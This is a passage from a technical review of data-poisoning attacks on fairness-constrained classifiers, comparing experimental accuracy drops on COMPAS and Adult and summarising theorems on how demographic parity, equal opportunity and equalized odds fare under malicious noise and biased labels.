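Filtering also shrank the smallest subgroup in COMPAS, minority-group members with positive labels. The published percentages imply that this subgroup made up about 820 of the original 5,278 defendants, or 16 percent. Nearly 600 of them were hard examples. The filter therefore cut the subgroup's share of the training data by more than half and gave the attacker many records that contradict the remaining ones.

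Even adding 211 records drawn at random from the COMPAS pool lowered the fair models' accuracy, from 93.5 to 89.2 percent with $\delta = 0.01$ and from 87.4 to 84.3 percent with exact fairness. The unconstrained model's accuracy did not fall. About 47 of the 211 records would be hard examples from the smallest subgroup. If the model got only the hard examples wrong, its error rate among people with positive labels would be about 23 percent in the minority group and 7 percent in the majority group, so the fairness constraint would require it to correct the gap. On Adult, random additions made almost no difference.

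### Results on unfiltered data

Two other studies trained fair models on COMPAS and reported no such filter. The models' accuracies before the attack were between 66 and 68 percent, which suggests that these studies kept the hard examples.

In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained linear models to have nearly equal true positive rates across groups. Their attacker could invent features and group memberships, which made it far more powerful than one limited to choosing real records. In the main COMPAS experiment, the strongest attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowered accuracy only from 65.6 to 63.0 percent. When they required the poison to stay closer to the center of its class, one attack lowered accuracy to 58.1 percent, and at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ another lowered it to 51.5. On a version of Adult with equal numbers of positive and negative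 labels, the strongest attack lowered accuracy from 81.7 percent to 76.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and to 68.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.15$.

These drops are mostly smaller than those on the filtered COMPAS data, but the experiments differ in more than filtering. Xu and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.15 on COMPAS and picked the best of several trained models using a clean validation set, which helps the defender. They also did not attack an unconstrained model, so the drops can't be attributed to the fairness constraint.

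In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared their proposed defense with other models, including an unconstrained logistic regression. They flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training records, all in one group, choosing the flips that would lower accuracy most. The fair models aimed for a form of demographic parity. One used a penalty for unfairness, one gave some examples more weight, and one trained against a second network that tried to guess each person's group from the prediction. The table shows the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points.

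| Data | Unconstrained | Fairness penalty | Reweighted examples | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 4.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Adult | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 20.4 |

A fair model lost more accuracy than the unconstrained one in four of the nine comparisons and less in the other five. The model trained against a second network did very badly on real data, but models trained for the same goal in two other ways did not, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the goal. The main results include no error ranges for these models, and the differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

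This is the best available check on whether the pattern in Chang and colleagues' results holds generally, and it gives only weak support. It is also a less demanding test, because the attack was not designed around the fairness constraint and demographic parity may be harder to exploit than equalized odds.

### Whether the attacks were equally strong

Chang and colleagues used three attacks against the fair models and one against the unconstrained model. Taking the worst of three results makes the fair models look somewhat more vulnerable. But the attack on the unconstrained model, which is essentially the min-max attack, was also one of the three, and it ignores the fairness gap completely. The comparison can therefore be repeated with identical poison. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

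| Poison chosen for the unconstrained model | Unconstrained | Fair, $\delta = 0.1$ | Fair, $\delta = 0.01$ | Fair, $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sampling | 6.1 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| COMPAS, labeling | 8.9 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| Adult, sampling | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Adult, labeling | 5.0 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The fair models lost more in all twelve comparisons, even though the attacker chose the poison to target the unconstrained model. This is stronger evidence than the headline figures because any bias from tailoring the attack favors the fair models.

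The comparison does not settle how vulnerable the unconstrained model is. The min-max attack, which Chang and colleagues call optimal, is nearly optimal only for an objective that includes the loss on the poisoned records themselves. The unconstrained model kept misclassifying almost all of those records, so much of the attack's effect may have been high loss on them rather than lower accuracy on other records. An attack that chose records the model would fit might do more damage. To close the gap on COMPAS, it would have to lower the unconstrained model's accuracy by another 14 points without doing more damage to the fair model with $\delta = 0.01$. Suya and colleagues found that four attacks performed similarly on unconstrained linear models, which makes so large an improvement unlikely, though those attacks were not limited to a pool of real records.

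### Other attacks and another fairness criterion

Van and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on fair SVMs, using the same filtering of COMPAS and averaging over five runs. They did not test an unconstrained model for comparison, so their experiments show how poorly fair models can perform under attack, but not whether the fairness constraint causes the poor performance.

In a partial replication, Van and colleagues ran Chang and colleagues' sampling attack against the reductions approach with $\delta = 0.1$. Accuracy fell from 94.9 to 82.4 percent, close to the earlier result for logistic regression, but the fairness gap on test data also fell, from 0.10 to 0.07. The earlier study had found a gap of 0.29 with Algorithm 2 but only 0.12 with Algorithm 1, the version that Van and colleagues describe. The attack seems to reduce accuracy more reliably than it reduces fairness.

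Three of the attacks tested, influence, KKT and min-max, were older ones designed for unconstrained models. The influence attack reduced the post-processed model's accuracy from 87.7 to 65.3 percent, the lowest any attack achieved against it, probably because post-processing starts by training an unconstrained model. The attack damages that model as usual, and the correction then lowers accuracy further. The influence attack was less effective against the reductions approach, where it left accuracy at 84.1 percent with $\delta = 0.05$. An attack by Van and colleagues that modified features lowered it to 77.3 percent. The three older attacks could also set features and labels freely, so their success against post-processing partly reflects a more powerful attacker.

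The next table gives accuracy before the attack and after the most damaging attack they tested, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The last row is the post-processed model, and the other rows are models that use the reductions approach.

| Tolerance | Equalized odds | Drop (points) | Demographic parity | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.12$ | 95.0% to 79.1% | 15.9 | 88.7% to 82.6% | 6.1 |
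| $\delta = 0.1$ | 94.9% to 78.8% | 16.1 | 86.7% to 80.0% | 6.7 |
| $\delta = 0.07$ | 94.9% to 78.0% | 16.9 | 80.3% to 75.2% | 5.1 |
| $\delta = 0.05$ | 94.8% to 77.3% | 17.5 | 76.8% to 72.0% | 4.8 |
| $\delta = 0$ | 87.7% to 65.3% | 22.4 | 85.9% to 78.4% | 7.5 |

Under equalized odds, models with stricter constraints lost slightly more accuracy when attacked. Under demographic parity, the drops were less than half as large, and within the reductions approach they did not grow as the tolerance tightened. However, strict demographic parity had already reduced accuracy by about 12 points before any attack.

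Demographic parity is harder to exploit, probably because it compares approval rates across whole groups. The minority group has about 840 clean training records, so 211 people added by an attacker would make up 20 percent of it. Equalized odds compares true positive rates, which are calculated only from people with positive labels, and the same 211 people would make up 58 percent of that subgroup of the minority.

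Poisoning can make a fair model more accurate. With demographic parity at $\delta = 0.05$, the min-max attack raised accuracy from 76.8 to 81.8 percent, while the fairness gap on test data grew from 0.10 to 0.17. The poison probably made the groups' approval rates look more alike on the training data, which would let the learner return to a more accurate but less fair model. Jo and colleagues designed their attack to produce this effect. The min-max result would be a success for an attacker trying to defeat the constraint, but not for one trying to lower accuracy.

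### Replications, other models and larger data sets

A limited search of the literature up to late 2026 found no study that repeats Chang and colleagues' full comparison, which used attacks designed for both kinds of model, on larger data sets or with deep networks. The claim that fairness makes models easier to poison has nevertheless become established. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defenses against one risk affect others, lists poisoning as more effective against fair models. It cites four earlier papers for this claim and adds no experiment to test it. At least one of these papers describes attacks by Mehrabi and colleagues, which made unconstrained models less fair and so did not test the claim.

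Most later work is about attacks meant to make models unfair. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) attacks four methods that transform people's records to hide their group before any classifier uses them. On COMPAS and a survey of drug use, poisoning 5 to 15 percent of the training data increased violations of demographic parity for all four. *Fairis* (2026) covers collaborative training, in which several parties build a model without pooling their data. It describes an attack that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90 percent. An existing fairness-aware method for combining the parties' updates reportedly failed to contain the attack.

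*Like Oil and Water* (2025), which provides the closest evidence on a related kind of learner, found that methods designed to amplify underrepresented groups in training also amplify poisoned examples. A broader comparison could now use the software library released in *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which tests how a defense against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. The library supports models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with billions of parameters.

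## What theory says about the cost of a fairness constraint under attack

Unlike experiments, which test particular attacks on particular models, theorems can cover every possible attack, although usually for the data that suit the attacker best. They show that the accuracy a model can lose under a fairness constraint depends on which statistic the constraint equalizes. If an adversary controls a small fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, the worst-case loss of accuracy is on the order of $\alpha$ both without a constraint and under demographic parity, but on the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, a learner may do no better than random guessing.

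### Malicious noise and the unconstrained benchmark

The theorems assume malicious noise, a model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. In this model, an adversary replaces a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha < 1/2$ of the training records, and knows the learning algorithm, the source of the data and all the other records. On average there are $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ poisoned records for each clean one, which is the poisoning ratio $\varepsilon$ from earlier sections.

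Consider a learner with unlimited data that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Let $\hat h$ be its choice and $h^*$ the classifier that is most accurate on clean data. At worst, $h^*$ gets every poisoned record wrong and $\hat h$ gets every one right. Since $\hat h$ makes no more training mistakes than $h^*$,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{err}(\hat h) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{err}(h^*) + \alpha$$

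where err is the error rate on clean data. The poison therefore costs at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in accuracy, or about 1 point when $\alpha$ is 1 percent.

Suppose 1 percent of a lender's applicants are identical on paper, and an adversary adds an equal number of copies with the opposite label. The learner cannot tell which label is genuine, so a deterministic classifier may get all of these applicants wrong. Kearns and Li proved in the 1980s that a learner that returns a deterministic classifier cannot guarantee a lower error. A classifier that tosses a coin for each of these applicants gets only half of them wrong on average. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomized classifiers can achieve this halved error in general, with a reasonable amount of data.

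This benchmark does not hold for the models used in most experiments. Logistic regression and SVMs minimize a smoother loss instead of the number of mistakes, and a few extreme records can dominate that loss. On the Enron emails, adding 3 percent poisoned data raised an SVM's error by 32 percentage points, more than ten times the benchmark's limit. The theorems therefore compare idealized learners with and without a fairness constraint.

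### Why small groups are easy to distort

A fairness constraint compares rates within groups, and a few records can change the rate in a small group a lot. Suppose a group makes up a share $r$ of the clean data. After the attack, its clean members make up $(1-\alpha)r$ of the training data, and the adversary can add up to $\alpha$ more. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that a fixed classifier's approval rate in the group can then shift by at most

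$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 percent, the limits are as follows:

| Group's share of the clean data | Largest shift in its approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 points |
| 5% | 17 points |
| 10% | 9 points |
| 50% | 2 points |

The shift reaches these limits only if the classifier approves everyone or no one in the group before the attack. If it approves half of them, the largest possible shift is half as big.

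For equal opportunity, the same formula limits the change in a group's true positive rate, but $r$ becomes the share of the data made up of group members with positive labels. This share is smaller, so the rate is easier to distort. For the smallest COMPAS subgroup, the formula gives the 58-point shift calculated earlier.

### No learner can guarantee fairness

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked how close any learner can come to the best available classifier in both accuracy and fairness. They used Kearns and Li's technique of constructing two populations that require different classifiers but look identical after the attack.

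Their construction for demographic parity, shown here with 10,000 loan applicants of whom 500 are in group B, has four types of applicant. The lender cannot distinguish between people of the same type.

| Type | Number of people | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,450 | Group A, repay | Group A, repay |
| 2 | 450 | Group B, default | Group B, default |
| 3 | 50 | Group B, repay | Group A, default |
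| 4 | 50 | Group A, default | Group B, repay |

The learner must choose between two classifiers. Both approve type 1 and reject type 2. One approves type 3 and rejects type 4, which is right for every applicant in population 1. The other rejects type 3 and approves type 4, which is right for every applicant in population 2.

The adversary adds 100 records, about 1 percent of the total. Fifty are of type 3 and 50 are of type 4, with the group and label that those types would have in the other population. This makes the training data the same whichever population is real. Therefore, for at least one of the two populations, the learner has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong classifier, however much data it has.

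The wrong classifier makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent. It approves nobody in group B, when it should approve 10 percent, and everybody in group A, when it should approve 99.5 percent. The gap in approval rates rises from 89.5 to 100 points. In general, if the groups have shares $P_0$ and $P_1$, with $P_0$ the smaller, the adversary can force at least these increases over the right classifier:

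$$\text{error:}\;\; \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\; 2P_0P_1\Big\} \qquad\quad \text{unfairness:}\;\; \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\; 1\Big\}$$

The extra unfairness is on the order of $\alpha/P_0$. For the 5 percent group in the example it is 10.5 points, and for two equal groups it would be 2 points.

The right classifier in this example is very unfair, so we can learn little from the example about a lender who enforces demographic parity. The equal opportunity version is more informative because the right classifier in it makes no mistakes and has no fairness gap. If 2.5 percent of applicants are group B members who would repay, poisoning 1 percent of the training data can force a gap of 20 percentage points.

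Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that an adversary can cause unfairness without reducing accuracy. Suppose everyone of types 3 and 4 would repay, and the two populations differ only in which type belongs to group B. Either classifier then wrongly rejects 50 people, so both have an error rate of 0.5 percent. The adversary adds records that are genuine except for their group, and the learner may still pick the classifier with 10.5 points more unfairness. A lender who checked only accuracy on clean data would not notice the unfairness. It could go undetected for a long time if the lender did not record new applicants' groups.

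These lower bounds apply to every learner that must choose from the same classifiers, including one with no fairness constraint. They show that poisoning can make any model unfair, but not that a fairness constraint makes it less accurate. They also depend on the limited set of classifiers available to the learner. In the four-type example, a classifier that could use group membership could classify types 3 and 4 correctly in both populations by approving members of group B and rejecting members of group A.

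Konstantinov and Lampert proved upper limits of the same order for two kinds of learner. One minimizes its training error plus a multiple of its fairness gap. The other looks for a classifier that is nearly the best on both measures. If some classifier is the best on both and data are unlimited, the second learner's excess error is at most $6\alpha$, and its excess unfairness is at most

$$\frac{8\alpha}{P_0/3 + \alpha}$$

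The constants make the bound too loose to reassure a lender. When 1 percent of the data is poisoned and a group makes up 5 percent of the data, the upper bound on the fairness gap is 3, which rules nothing out because the gap can never exceed 1.

### Demographic parity with randomized classifiers

Blum and colleagues studied a learner that must be exactly fair on the training data it receives, poison included. They asked how much accuracy it loses on clean data compared with the best exactly fair classifier that it could have learned without the attack. Their learner can treat the groups differently and can randomize. It follows an ordinary classifier $h$ with probability $1-p$, and otherwise ignores the applicant's features and approves with probability $q$:

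$$h_{p,q}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 1 \text{ with probability } q,\ \text{else } 0 & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants are in group B, and the best fair classifier approves half of each group. The adversary adds 100 group B applicants whom this classifier rejects. The classifier's approval rate for group B on the training data falls to 250 in 600, or 41.7 percent.

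To restore the rate, the learner approves each member of group B automatically with probability $1/7$ and otherwise follows the classifier. On the training data, this approves 50 of the 350 people the classifier rejects, bringing the total to 300 of 600. Among real applicants, it approves about 36 of the 250 people in group B the classifier would reject. Even if all 36 default, accuracy falls by only 0.36 percentage points.

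The loss is small because only a small group can need a large correction. If a group makes up a share $r$ of the population, the adversary can shift its rate by at most about $\alpha/r$. Correcting that shift changes decisions only within the group, so the share of all decisions that change is at most on the order of $\alpha$. The changes for both groups add up to at most $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A learner that picks the fair classifier with the fewest training mistakes can lose at most another $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by the same argument as for the unconstrained benchmark. With 1 percent poison, the total loss is at most about 3 percentage points.

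The guarantee covers accuracy on real applicants but fairness only on the training data. In the example, the corrected classifier approves 57 percent of real applicants in group B and 50 percent in group A. The lender has kept nearly all of its accuracy, but the adversary has created a gap of 7 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

### Equal opportunity and the square root

Under equal opportunity, the adversary can do more damage by making a good classifier appear to miss qualified people in a small group. Suppose group B has 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, half of each group would repay, and a classifier can separate repayers from defaulters perfectly. The adversary adds 100 records that look exactly like group B's defaulters but are labeled "repaid".

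The perfect classifier rejects all of these records, so its true positive rate for group B drops to 500 in 600, or 83.3 percent, while for group A it stays at 100 percent. The learner can close the gap in two ways:

- It can approve everyone who looks like the poisoned records. This restores group B's rate, but it also approves 500 real defaulters, which costs 5 points of accuracy.
- It can reject a sixth of the people in group A who would repay. This is 750 mistakes, or 7.5 points.

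Any randomized mixture of the two still loses at least 5 points, because the poisoned records are indistinguishable from the real defaulters. An unconstrained learner loses nothing here, because the 500 real defaulters outnumber the 100 poisoned records.

The loss depends on the size of group B. The table gives the loss in percentage points, with the number of poisoned records fixed at 100.

| Group B's share | Approving group B's defaulters | Rejecting repayers in group A | Loss under equal opportunity |
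|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the group is very small, the learner can give up on accuracy within it with little overall loss, and if it is large, the adversary cannot shift the group's true positive rate far. The loss from approving the group's defaulters grows in proportion to its share $r$, while the loss from rejecting repayers in group A shrinks roughly as $\alpha/r$. The two losses are similar when $r^2$ is close to $\alpha$, so the worst case is a group with a share near $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where the loss is also on the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

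Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid a loss on the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$, even with randomized classifiers, and that their randomized learner never does worse than this order. The upper bound assumes that a reasonable share of each group has positive labels, such as one in twenty. Relative to the unconstrained benchmark, the loss is greatest when little of the data is poisoned, because $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is ten times $\alpha$ at 1 percent and a hundred times $\alpha$ at 0.01 percent.

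### Equalized odds

Equalized odds also ties the groups' false positive rates together, so the learner can no longer confine the damage to the small group. Suppose group B has only 100 members, half of whom would repay. For each of them, the adversary adds an identical record with the opposite label. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Every kind of person in group B now appears equally often with both labels. Whatever share $p$ of these records a classifier approves, its true positive rate and false positive rate for group B are both $p$.
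2. Equalized odds requires the same two rates in group A, so the classifier must approve a share $p$ of the people there who would repay and the same share of those who would default.
3. Group A has 4,950 people of each kind. The classifier wrongly rejects $(1-p) \times 4{,}950$ and wrongly approves $p \times 4{,}950$, which adds up to 4,950 mistakes for any $p$.

The fair learner misclassifies half of group A, even if a perfect classifier was available before the attack. An unconstrained learner can classify group A perfectly and at worst misclassifies all 100 people in group B, which lowers its accuracy by 1 point. This is the clearest theoretical case of a fairness constraint making a learner more vulnerable.

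Under an equal opportunity constraint, the learner can withstand the same attack by approving everyone in group B. Its true positive rate there is then 100 percent, and it can match that rate in group A by approving everyone who repays and no one who defaults.

The adversary can copy every member of group B only if its budget is about as large as the group. For larger groups, it can still use the earlier attack with relabeled defaulters. The learner can no longer keep its loss small by approving those defaulters, because it would also have to approve the defaulters in group A. Its loss therefore comes from rejecting repayers in group A, and is 7.5 points when group B is 10 percent of the total and 1 point when the two groups are equal in size.

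### How the fairness definitions rank

Blum and colleagues applied similar arguments to several other definitions. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. After the copying attack, half of the records the classifier approves in group B are labeled "repaid", whichever ones it approves. The learner must therefore approve one defaulter for every repayer it approves in group A, so half of its decisions there are wrong.

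Calibration applies to models that give each applicant a score. In each group, 60 percent of the people with a score of 60 percent should repay. The learner can meet this requirement by adjusting each group's scores separately, so poison in group B does not affect group A. If 50 of the 1,000 records with a given score are poisoned, that score moves by at most 5 percentage points. The average change across all applicants is on the order of $\alpha$. This result measures changes in scores rather than wrong decisions, and assumes the learner can choose new score levels after the attack.

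The protection disappears if the groups must also receive each score equally often, a condition that Blum and colleagues call parity calibration. The copying attack forces the learner to give everyone in group B a score of 50 percent, and the parity condition then forces it to do the same in group A.

| Fairness definition | Worst-case loss | With about 1 percent poison |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order $\alpha$ | At most about 3 points |
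| Calibration | Order $\alpha$ | Scores change by about 1 point on average |
| Equal opportunity | Order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 5 points with a 10 percent group |
| Equalized odds | Constant | Half of group A wrong, with a 1 percent group |
| Predictive parity | Constant | Half of group A wrong, with a 1 percent group |
| Parity calibration | Constant | Half of group A wrong, with a 1 percent group |

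The ranking matches the limited experimental evidence. On COMPAS, models constrained to satisfy demographic parity lost less than half as much accuracy as models constrained to satisfy equalized odds.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Blum and colleagues present their results as more optimistic than those of Konstantinov and Lampert. They say the earlier paper shows that any proper learner, one that must return a classifier from its original set, can lose a constant amount of accuracy under demographic parity and equal opportunity.

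The earlier theorems do not state this. Their lower bound on the excess error never exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, the unconstrained benchmark. Konstantinov and Lampert write that the adversary can force a constant increase in the loss when the minority group is very small, but that constant is $2P_0P_1$, and it applies only when it is no larger than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Their limit of $6\alpha$ also holds for a proper learner, but only when one classifier is the best in both accuracy and fairness.

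Most of the difference comes from requiring exact fairness on the poisoned data, which Konstantinov and Lampert do not do. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a learner can choose only between a perfect classifier and one that approves everyone. A single poisoned record can make the perfect classifier's approval rates differ slightly between the groups. A learner required to equalize the rates exactly must then approve everyone and gets half of its decisions wrong, however small $\alpha$ is.

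A constant loss for proper learners is therefore correct under Blum and colleagues' definition, but it comes more from the strictness of the requirement than from the adversary's power. Chance differences in a finite sample would cause the same loss without any poison. Randomization solves the problem by giving the learner a continuous range of classifiers between the two.

A large enough fairness tolerance $\delta$ would also solve this problem. If $\delta$ is at least as large as any gap the adversary can create, the best fair classifier still satisfies the constraint after the attack, and the loss is at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by the benchmark argument. With 1 percent poison and a group that makes up 5 percent of the data, demographic parity requires a tolerance of about 0.17, far looser than the 0.01 to 0.12 in the main experiments.

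The papers agree more closely on fairness toward real applicants. Randomizing evenly between the two classifiers in the four-type example would halve the expected extra unfairness, from 10.5 to about 5 points. Blum and colleagues' learner also allows this kind of harm, as the 7-point gap in the demographic parity example shows.

### How much the assumptions matter

A tolerance reduces the loss under equal opportunity much more than under equalized odds. In the example with a 10 percent group, the poison creates a true positive rate gap of 16.7 points. With $\delta = 0.1$, the learner has to close only 6.7 points, and the loss falls from 5 points to 2. Under equalized odds with a 1 percent group, the same tolerance lets group A's true positive rate exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 points, so at least 40 percent of the decisions for that group are still wrong.

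The assumption that a group is about as small as the adversary's budget can hold in practice, because equalized odds depends on the smallest combination of group and label. In the COMPAS experiments, that combination was smaller than the amount of poison. Better guarantees are possible if every group is large compared with the budget. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) gives such guarantees against an adversary who changes people's recorded group memberships.

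The attacks on equal opportunity and equalized odds also don't need all the capabilities that malicious noise gives an attacker. They use copies of real records with flipped labels, which an attacker limited to adversarial labeling could supply. Their more demanding assumption is that the learner can't distinguish poisoned records from genuine ones. Someone who rechecked the labels in a small group against the original loan files could tell them apart.

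Blum and colleagues assume unlimited data to isolate the adversary's effect. In a real training set of 2,000 records, a group making up 5 percent of the records has 100 members, and chance alone gives its approval rate a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with finite data no learner can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups, even if the data contain no errors and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. More data reduces this sampling error, but no amount of data can bring the adversary's damage below the lower bounds.

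### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

In *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) studied the most accurate fair classifier for a given population. If the classifier must be deterministic, a small corruption of the data can cause a disproportionate change in its accuracy. If it can randomize, the change is at most proportional to the corruption under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). The classifier needs to randomize on at most one data point.

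A proportional limit for equal opportunity can be reconciled with the $\sqrt{\alpha}$ lower bound if the constant of proportionality grows as groups shrink, which is likely. In the earlier example, the loss for a large group of fixed share $r$ is roughly $\alpha/r$, which is proportional to $\alpha$. The square root appears only when a group's share is close to $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

Square-root losses can also occur without a fairness constraint. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that excess error under targeted attacks has a lower bound that grows with the square root of the poisoning budget. An unconstrained learner's advantage under malicious noise may therefore not extend to every kind of attack.

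Blanc's work suggests that some fairness conditions can support robustness. Multiaccuracy requires a model's errors to average out within each of many overlapping groups. Blanc showed that achieving it is equivalent to learning with optimal error when an adversary corrupts labels in a particular way. A model that is both multiaccurate and calibrated can be converted into an optimal learner for malicious noise. These conditions compare a model's predictions with the outcomes in each group, whereas equalized odds requires error rates to match across groups.

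## Biased data that a fairness constraint can correct

The worst-case theorems assume an adversary who picks the most harmful records. Much bad data instead follows a simpler pattern, as when loan officers list a certain share of one group's late payers as defaulters. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equal opportunity constraint can completely undo this kind of damage. Under their assumptions, even a lender who cares only about accuracy has a reason to impose the constraint.

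### The bias model

The data for group A are accurate, and group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. The best possible classifier approves the same share of applicants in each group, and its probability of being wrong is $e$ for every applicant. The two groups therefore have the same true repayment rate. The learner may use a different rule for each group.

Two kinds of bias can then affect group B:

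- **Under-representation:** each person who repaid stays in the data only with probability $\beta_+$, and each person who defaulted only with probability $\beta_-$.
- **Label bias:** each remaining person who repaid appears as a defaulter with probability $\nu$.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In each group, half the applicants have strong applications and half have weak ones. Of the strong applicants, 80 percent repay, compared with 20 percent of the weak applicants. The best classifier approves only the strong applicants and is right 80 percent of the time. But the lender's records wrongly list 40 percent of group B's repayers as defaulters.

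| Group B | People | Repaid | Recorded as repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 480 (48%) |
| Weak applications | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

An unconstrained learner rejects everyone in group B, because approving the strong applicants would produce 520 mistakes on the records and rejecting them would produce 480. Its true accuracy in group B is 50 percent, which lowers overall accuracy from 80 to 74 percent.

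Under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it must also reject everyone in group A. That would add 2,400 mistakes in group A to avoid 40 in group B. The best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels, because it approves 80 percent of recorded repayers in each group (480 of 600 in group B and 3,200 of 4,000 in group A). The learner therefore returns it, even if no one knows that the labels are biased.

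The bias cancels out because it removes the same fraction of strong and weak repayers. If the best classifier approves a share $p$ of each group, its true positive rate on group B's records is

$$\frac{p(1-e)\,\beta_+(1-\nu)}{p(1-e)\,\beta_+(1-\nu) + (1-p)\,e\,\beta_+(1-\nu)} = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e}$$

which is the same as for group A.

### When the best classifier wins

Looking fair is not enough, because another fair classifier might make fewer mistakes on the biased records. Blum and Stangl show that only two rivals matter. Any pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity can be adjusted, without adding recorded mistakes, until it differs from the best classifier in one direction only and by the same amount in both groups. The number of mistakes changes linearly with that amount, so the minimum is at one end: the best classifier, rejecting everyone or approving everyone. The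 best classifier beats both rivals when

$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - e\beta_-\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\beta_- - e\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

The first line rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out approving everyone. In the example, the second always holds and the first reduces to $0.6 - 0.64r > 0$, so the constraint works unless group B makes up at least about 94 percent of the population. More generally, if group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works for any amount of either bias short of removing or relabeling everyone.

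### Other remedies

Equalized odds also corrects under-representation, because dropping people at random within a group and label leaves both error rates unchanged. Equalized odds fails under label bias, however. In the example, the best classifier appears to approve 520 of group B's 1,400 recorded defaulters, or 37 percent, compared with 20 percent in group A. If the learner can randomize, it equalizes these rates by approving 23 percent of group A's weak applicants and rejecting 6 percent of group A's strong ones. The resulting classifier's true accuracy is 73 percent, slightly lower than with no constraint.

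Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose a perfect classifier exists and half of each group would repay, but half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. The perfect classifier then approves half of group A but only a third of the recorded members of group B, which violates parity.

Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is inadequate for label bias too, but relabeling people does not change how many of them a classifier approves. In the example, the best classifier still approves half of each group, and a learner constrained by demographic parity returns it.

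A lender can also reweight the data, giving group B's recorded repayers extra weight until they make up the same share of their group as in group A. Here the weight is 1,400/600, or 2.33, so the 480 strong repayers count as 1,120 against 520 recorded defaulters, and the learner approves strong applicants again. This can fail when both biases are present. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in group B would repay and a perfect classifier exists. If two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the data and half of the repayers are relabeled, 150 of the remaining 600 people are recorded as repayers. That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the people who should be approved are recorded as defaulters.

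| Remedy | Repayers missing | Repayers relabeled | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works | Generally fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

The two inequalities, or similar conditions, must still hold for the constraints to work.

### How far the result extends

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) relaxes several of these assumptions. It still requires the groups to have equal repayment rates, but the best classifier's error rate may vary between applicants as long as it never exceeds some limit below one half. The same two inequalities, with that limit in place of $e$, are then sufficient, and they are also necessary when the error rate is constant.

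They also give an exact condition for demographic parity. For label bias alone, it is the same as the condition for equal opportunity, which agrees with the example. For under-representation, however, the condition seems to imply recovery when half of group B's repayers are missing, although the perfect classifier violates parity there. The label-bias result is therefore safer to rely on.

For populations of any shape, the classifier may decline to decide on applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict. If the best classifier of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the applicants it does decide on, a learner under that constraint matches it on those applicants.

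The result is weaker when the learner must choose from a restricted set of classifiers, such as linear ones. It then holds only if the best classifier in the set is fair and remains the best after small changes to the label probabilities. If that classifier can withstand changes of about 5 percent and group B is a fifth of the population, the guarantee covers relabeling up to 25 percent of group B's repayers, but not the 40 percent in the example.

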